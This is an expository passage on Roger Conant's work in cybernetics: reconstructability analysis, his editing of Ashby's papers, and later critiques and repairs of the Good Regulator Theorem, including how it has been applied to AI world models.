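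Levis extended the model to teams and their equipment. A database whose contents never change has no entropy, but it still adds to the workload by requiring coordination whenever the user switches between procedures that consult it. Early results also indicated that a badly designed decision aid could increase the load it was meant to reduce. These findings come from calculations with the model, not from observing people at work.

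Both papers calculate a decision maker's blockage as the whole entropy of the input minus the throughput. This agrees with the general law only if the internal variables together preserve everything in the input. A clerk who copies the first report, reads it out and never looks at the second has an activity of 2 bits. The papers' formula would give him 1 bit of blockage for the report he ignored, and the four terms would then add up to 3 bits. Under the general law, the ignored report adds nothing to blockage because its information never enters the system.

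A bigger difficulty is that G depends on how finely someone describes the system. If the clerk's ledger has a carbon copy of the first entry, his activity and coordination each rise by one bit, although he has made no further decisions. The 10 bits counted for switching also depend on listing five variables per procedure, and a coarser list would reduce them. One can use G to compare two strategies within the same description, but it is a doubtful measure of how hard a person is working.

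### Rebuilding a system from its parts

In the second half of the 1970s, several people developed the search for subsystems into a broader method called reconstructability analysis. Klir, Gerrit Broekstra and Krippendorff did much of the early work. Their work built on a 1972 paper by Ashby and R. F. Madden on many-dimensional relations, and Klir later called the method an offspring of Ashby's theory of constraint.

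The analyst keeps only the data on certain groups of variables and tries to reconstruct the whole system's behaviour from them. Many different wholes may fit the groups. The analyst picks the one with the greatest entropy, because it adds no constraint beyond those in the groups, and then measures how far its entropy exceeds the real system's. With the four coins, the groups {1,2} and {3,4} reproduce the system exactly. The groups {1,3} and {2,4} give four independent coins, with 4 bits of entropy instead of 2. The 2-bit difference equals the transmission between those groups, so for separate groups the new method gives the same answer as the old one.

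Reconstructability analysis goes further by letting groups overlap. If a rumour passes from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Carol, and Carol hears it from nobody else, the groups {Ann, Bob} and {Bob, Carol} are enough to rebuild the whole. Any division into separate groups would lose some information about that chain. For the hall light, even all three pairs together are not enough. The pairs look the same as those of three independent coin tosses, so the rebuilt system has 3 bits of entropy instead of the real system's 2.

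The mathematics is also harder when three pairs form a loop. For the rumour, one can add the entropies of the two groups and subtract Bob's, which has been counted twice. No such sum works in general for a loop, so a computer has to approach the answer by repeated adjustment. Krippendorff's retrospective, *Ross Ashby's Information Theory*, describes how Ashby's extension of information theory failed in one respect while it was contributing to reconstructability analysis, and what a solution eventually required.

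Conant published on these questions throughout the period, including *Structural Modeling Using a Simple Information Measure* in 1980. The following year, the *International Journal of General Systems* devoted an issue to reconstructability analysis, which included his *Set-Theoretic Structure Modeling* and work by Klir, Broekstra and Krippendorff. A set-theoretic model records which combinations of values occur but not how often, so it suits cases where frequencies are unknown or unreliable.

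The search takes far longer when groups can overlap. Four variables allow 114 structures, five allow 6,894 and six allow more than seven million. Ashby and his colleagues worried about an absolute limit on such searches. The physicist Hans Bremermann had conjectured that no gram of matter can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. He calculated from this that a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. Klir showed that an ordinary problem can quickly exceed that figure. A designer who wants to build a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs and eight yes-or-no outputs, using as few copies of a two-input component as possible, might face 10¹⁵⁵ candidate functions.

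Klir concluded that the problem was practically unsolvable, but this does not quite follow. His figure is the number of candidates, and a good method may rule out nearly all of them without examining each one. Conant evidently did not regard the barrier as final, since he called a 1981 conference paper *How to Ignore Bremermann's Limit*. In 1988 he returned to the problem of size with *Extended Dependency Analysis of Large Systems*, the first part of which covers dynamic systems.

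### Too little data, and no arrows

A reliable estimate of the joint entropy of many variables needs many observations, however fast the computer. Ten variables with four values each have over a million possible combinations, and the observations must show how often the common ones occur. With too few observations, the entropy estimate is too low, so the transmission estimate is too high.

The error can be large. If twenty independent fair coins are tossed together a thousand times, their separate entropies will add up to almost 20 bits. But a thousand observations can show at most a thousand different combinations, so the estimated joint entropy cannot exceed about 10 bits. The formula then gives at least 10 bits of transmission among the coins, when the true value is zero. Conant knew of the problem, and his 1976 paper cites psychologists who had worked out corrections for it. Their corrections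 work well when there are many more observations than possible combinations, which is seldom the case in the large systems that interested him most.

Measuring the dependence between two variables does not show whether one causes the other, however much data there is. The title of *Communication Without a Channel* (1979) refers to variables that share information with no channel between them, such as two coins controlled by a third thing. Comparing one variable now with another a moment later often helps an analyst find the direction of influence, but it can mislead, since a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it.

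The data from the hall light don't show which variables affect which. Each of the three variables is in either state half the time, and any two of them determine the third. Someone with an unlimited record in three unlabelled columns could calculate the transmission exactly and still not know which column was the lamp. An experimenter could find out by removing the bulb, which puts out the light and leaves both switches where they were.

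## Editing Ashby, and Conant's standing since

In the 1970s Conant extended Ashby's information theory and also kept Ashby's own writings in circulation. Ashby died in 1972, and Conant's two-page notice, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, came out in 1974 near the front of the first issue of the *International Journal of General Systems*, which also contained Conant's paper on hierarchies.

### The anthology and the archive

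In 1981 Conant published *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of 31 of Ashby's papers and eight of his class handouts. Conant wrote a preface and an introduction, and Klir wrote the foreword. The papers are arranged by subject. They begin with the laws of mechanism, such as what keeps a large network stable, and end with intelligence and some general overviews. The four parts in between cover information flows, the limits of computation, regulation and the analysis of constraints. Conant published on all four himself, so the anthology partly reflects his own interests.

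Conant strongly favoured Ashby's later work. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists more than forty items that Ashby wrote before 1952, and Conant reprinted only one, a 1945 note in *Nature* on how controls affect stability. He left out the psychiatric research and the early articles on the homeostat, though Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* already covered the homeostat at length.

Conant also left out the 1970 paper on good regulators, which is stranger. The part on regulation has only two papers, from 1958 and 1960. He included several papers that Ashby wrote with other people, so joint authorship doesn't explain the omission. Perhaps he thought of the 1970 paper as more his own work than Ashby's, which would fit with his name coming first on it.

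Asaro also lists a 1967 piece by Ashby and Conant, "Information, Transmission and Redundancy in Regulatory Systems", which takes up seven pages of the BCL's annual summary. It came out a year before the 1968 technical report, so the two men were already working together on regulation while Conant was in Urbana.

Ashby had never published the handouts. Some of their titles suggest he was an entertaining teacher. They include "The Egyptian Steam Engine", "How Wrong Can You Get?" and "ASS", short for "Automatic Self-Strategiser". Another handout listed unsolved problems in cybernetics for students.

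Conant helped preserve more of this teaching material in the late 1990s. Peter Asaro, who was working in the BCL's archives, found references in von Foerster's letters to a set of scientific notebooks, and a rumour that Ashby, on his deathbed, had ordered his wife to destroy them. Asaro thought this out of character and began writing to Ashby's surviving students and colleagues. None of them led him to the notebooks, but Conant and several others supplied lecture notes and course materials for the University of Illinois Archives.

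Ashby's notebooks turned up in 1999 with his family, who had kept all 25 volumes, about 7,400 pages. The entries on "Conant's theorem" and Conant's thesis are still the best evidence of how the two men's ideas developed before 1970.

### Recognition

The American Society for Cybernetics' *ASC Awards* lists Conant as an honorary life fellow, elected in 2014. The society had chosen only four others by then, two of whom, Krippendorff and Umpleby, were also BCL graduates. The list doesn't give a reason for any of the five awards. *Living in Cybernetics* (Baron, Glanville and colleagues, 2015) reports that Conant and Umpleby received the honour in August 2014 at the society's fiftieth anniversary conference in Washington, DC. It doesn't give a reason either, or say whether Conant attended. The fellowship is the latest known dated event in his life.

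The Santa Fe Institute's reprint brought the 1970 paper to a different audience. In the accompanying commentary, the physicist Crutchfield reads the paper in light of later work on chaotic dynamics and information theory, and presents today's research on complex systems as reviving and extending Wiener's cybernetics. He also cites Conant's 1969 paper and his own work on the thermodynamics of requisite variety.

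Engineers may be less impressed. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at Urbana describes asking a friend and a teacher in electrical and computer engineering about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. Neither recognised it, and the teacher called it trivial after hearing an explanation. The student admits the sample was skewed.

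### What the proof leaves out

The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the 1970 paper on his blog in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not state their hypotheses and conclusion clearly, so he wrote his own guess at the core of the theorem. Others had the same trouble. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) mentions a request for a rigorous proof that had gone unanswered on a question-and-answer site for five years, even though, by his count, more than 1,700 works had cited the 1970 paper.

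The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he said the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He accepted the central argument, that an optimal regulator with no needless randomness always gives the same response to the same state. But he objected that this has little to do with what people usually mean by making a model, which is working out a system's structure or variables from partial information. A regulator that repeats the system's state as its response would count as a model of that system.

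A regulator that ignores the system can also count as a model, if one response works in every state. Suppose the weather is hot, mild or cold with equal probability, and a caretaker always closes the shutters, which keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather. This rule is an optimal mapping, but the weather has about 1.58 bits of entropy and the caretaker's behaviour has none. The transmission between them, Conant's favourite measure, is therefore zero, which means the "model" contains no information about the weather.

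One could object that the shutters do the regulating and the caretaker is hardly needed. Ashby's 1956 condition on the table of outcomes would exclude the example, but restoring that condition would also exclude every system that absorbs some disturbances by itself.

Wentworth also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge. Conant and Ashby first describe disturbances that reach the regulator by some route, but in the proof the regulator responds directly to the system's state, so it does not need to reconstruct that state. This is easy to fix if the regulator instead receives some other input from which it could work out the state exactly, because the same proof still works. The proof does not work as it stands if the input is incomplete, for example if the state is a string of ten binary digits and the regulator sees only five.

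### The trouble with thermostats

In the discussion of Harwood's explainer, Richard Kennaway argued that the theorem does not apply even to a household thermostat. Harwood had described a thermostat as measuring fluctuations in the outside temperature. Kennaway replied that a real one measures the room temperature, which it controls, so its action and the outcome depend on each other. The theorem's diagram has no such loop. Harwood suggested unrolling the loop into a series of time steps, but Kennaway did not accept this because a thermostat works in continuous time and still never senses the disturbance.

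Kennaway seems right about the feedback loop, though a single step of it does fit the theorem. Let the state be the room's temperature now, the response the heater's setting, and the outcome the temperature in ten minutes. "Heat if below 20" is then a mapping from states to responses, as the theorem requires. But Conant and Ashby's proof holds the probabilities of the states fixed while it compares regulators, and a thermostat's action now helps determine the room's later temperatures. Different thermostats therefore produce different state probabilities, so the proof does not compare them. This makes Conant and Ashby's claim that the theorem covers error control much weaker than it looks.

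### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth began his repair by replacing minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, so that some outcomes count as better than others. The regulator receives an input, possibly incomplete, that makes some states of the system more probable than others. If two inputs imply the same probabilities, the regulator faces the same decision and gains nothing by responding differently. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first calculated the probabilities and then discarded the input.

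He was not sure that this would hold for entropy, because choices that are good for each input separately can give a poor result overall. If a regulator always produces x after one input and y after another, there is no uncertainty about the outcome once the input is known. But if the two inputs are equally likely, the outcome overall has 1 bit of entropy.

Harwood settled the matter in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. If a regulator tosses a coin between two responses to some input, and the rest of its behaviour is fixed, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions it would get by always choosing one response or the other. A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than whichever of the two has less, so tossing the coin is worse than always choosing the better response unless both lead to the same distribution. Harwood's version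 also allows chance to affect the outcome, and does not need Conant and Ashby's assumption that only one distribution of outcomes achieves the minimum entropy.

Harwood stresses that all these results concern behaviour. A regulator may act as if it had calculated the probabilities without containing anything that represents them. Wentworth added a memory to get a model inside the regulator. Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator must decide what to keep from the first round before it learns its task in the second.

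Suppose a forecaster studies the evening sky and leaves a note for a colleague who answers the telephone overnight in a windowless office. The sky can look four ways, which imply a 90, 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of rain the next day. If the only caller is a walker who should take an umbrella whenever the chance is above 30 per cent, the note needs two versions, "take it" and "leave it". If the caller might instead be the organiser of a fair, who should cancel if the chance is above 70 per cent, the note needs three versions, because the organiser needs different advice at 90 and 50 per cent, and the walker at 50 and 10 per cent.

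Three notes are enough, because the two skies that imply a 90 per cent chance call for the same advice to everyone. The smallest adequate set of notes therefore has exactly one for each probability. The notes could read A, B and C, as long as the colleague knew the code. Wentworth's regulator must contain a model in this sense.

Wentworth's result depends on strong conditions. The regulator has to decide optimally and store as little information as it can, and its possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities matters to at least one of them. An ordinary thermostat has only one task, so it does not meet the last condition. Wentworth's result is a better reason than the 1970 proof to expect models in a versatile regulator, but it does not establish Conant and Ashby's claim about every good regulator.

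### Having a model

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues recover the claim that every good regulator is a model by redefining "model". Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model if its responses correspond to the system's states. Virgo and colleagues instead require that an observer be able to interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as new information comes in.

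They describe the regulator and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a set of good joint states. The regulator is good if there is some group of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it has entered. The observer then derives the regulator's beliefs from this group. When the regulator is in a certain state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the group.

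This works for a thermostat. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the room warms by one degree a step when the heater is on and cools by one degree a step when it is off. Starting at 19, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19, then repeats. The heater is on only at 19 or 20 and off only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore say the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 while it is heating, and at 20 or 21 while it is not.

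The beliefs also update correctly. From "19 or 20", one step of heating leads to "20 or 21". If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is true. If the sensor reads 20, the thermostat stays on and goes back to believing "19 or 20". It could have concluded that the room was at exactly 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget things it does not need. They prove that every good regulator under their definition has such an interpretation, without requiring simplicity or perfect knowledge. The proof handles feedback, but it covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, so Kennaway could still object to its treatment of time.

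A drawback is that very little now counts as having no model. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so an observer can credit it with the single, unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem cannot separate the interesting regulators from the doorstops. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice, in the 1970 paper, that designers start by building a model. If a doorstop has a model, a designer can get one without setting out to build it.

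### Claims about AI

AI researchers have lately become interested in "world models", an AI system's internal representations of its surroundings, and some have returned to the 1970 theorem. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, want to turn the theorem into a tool for designing such systems. They propose that a compressed model with enough states to match its environment could guide learning. They also discuss where this fails, for example when the environment behaves like a sandpile, with avalanches of unpredictable size that destabilize the regulator and may not leave it time to recover.

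Their version of the theorem differs slightly from Conant's. They write that a good regulator of a system "must contain a good approximation of that system" and describe the mapping between the two as one-to-one. The 1970 theorem requires neither, although the word "isomorphic" in Conant and Ashby's abstract suggests a one-to-one mapping.

Others have taken the theorem further. One reader of Harwood's explainer argued that an AI system that acts in the world is in effect regulating people, and would therefore need a model of how people form and revise their values. Another applied the theorem to the European Union's regulation of AI, and concluded that lawmakers who cannot see what developers are doing are bound to regulate badly. Both arguments may have merit, but the theorem doesn't support them, because it concerns a regulator that already responds to the full state of its system. Neither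 argument comes from Conant. The 1970 paper does not discuss the risks of AI, and the people who apply the theorem to AI quote nothing by him on the subject.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, acknowledge that Conant and Ashby's paper has inspired many people and that their own definition draws partly on its idea of a model. But they do not think the theorem is of much immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". This seems right, since a trained network usually receives information about only part of the situation, is rarely optimal, and there is no particular reason for it to be as simple as possible.

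Li and colleagues look for a world model in a network's internal activity rather than in its behaviour. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. Its network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. The network has learned the model only if no equally simple function could get the position straight from the camera image. Under that rule, a regulator that just copies its input has not learned a model, because the model was already in the data. Neither has a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored table of moves, though it would meet Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, which compares only states and responses.
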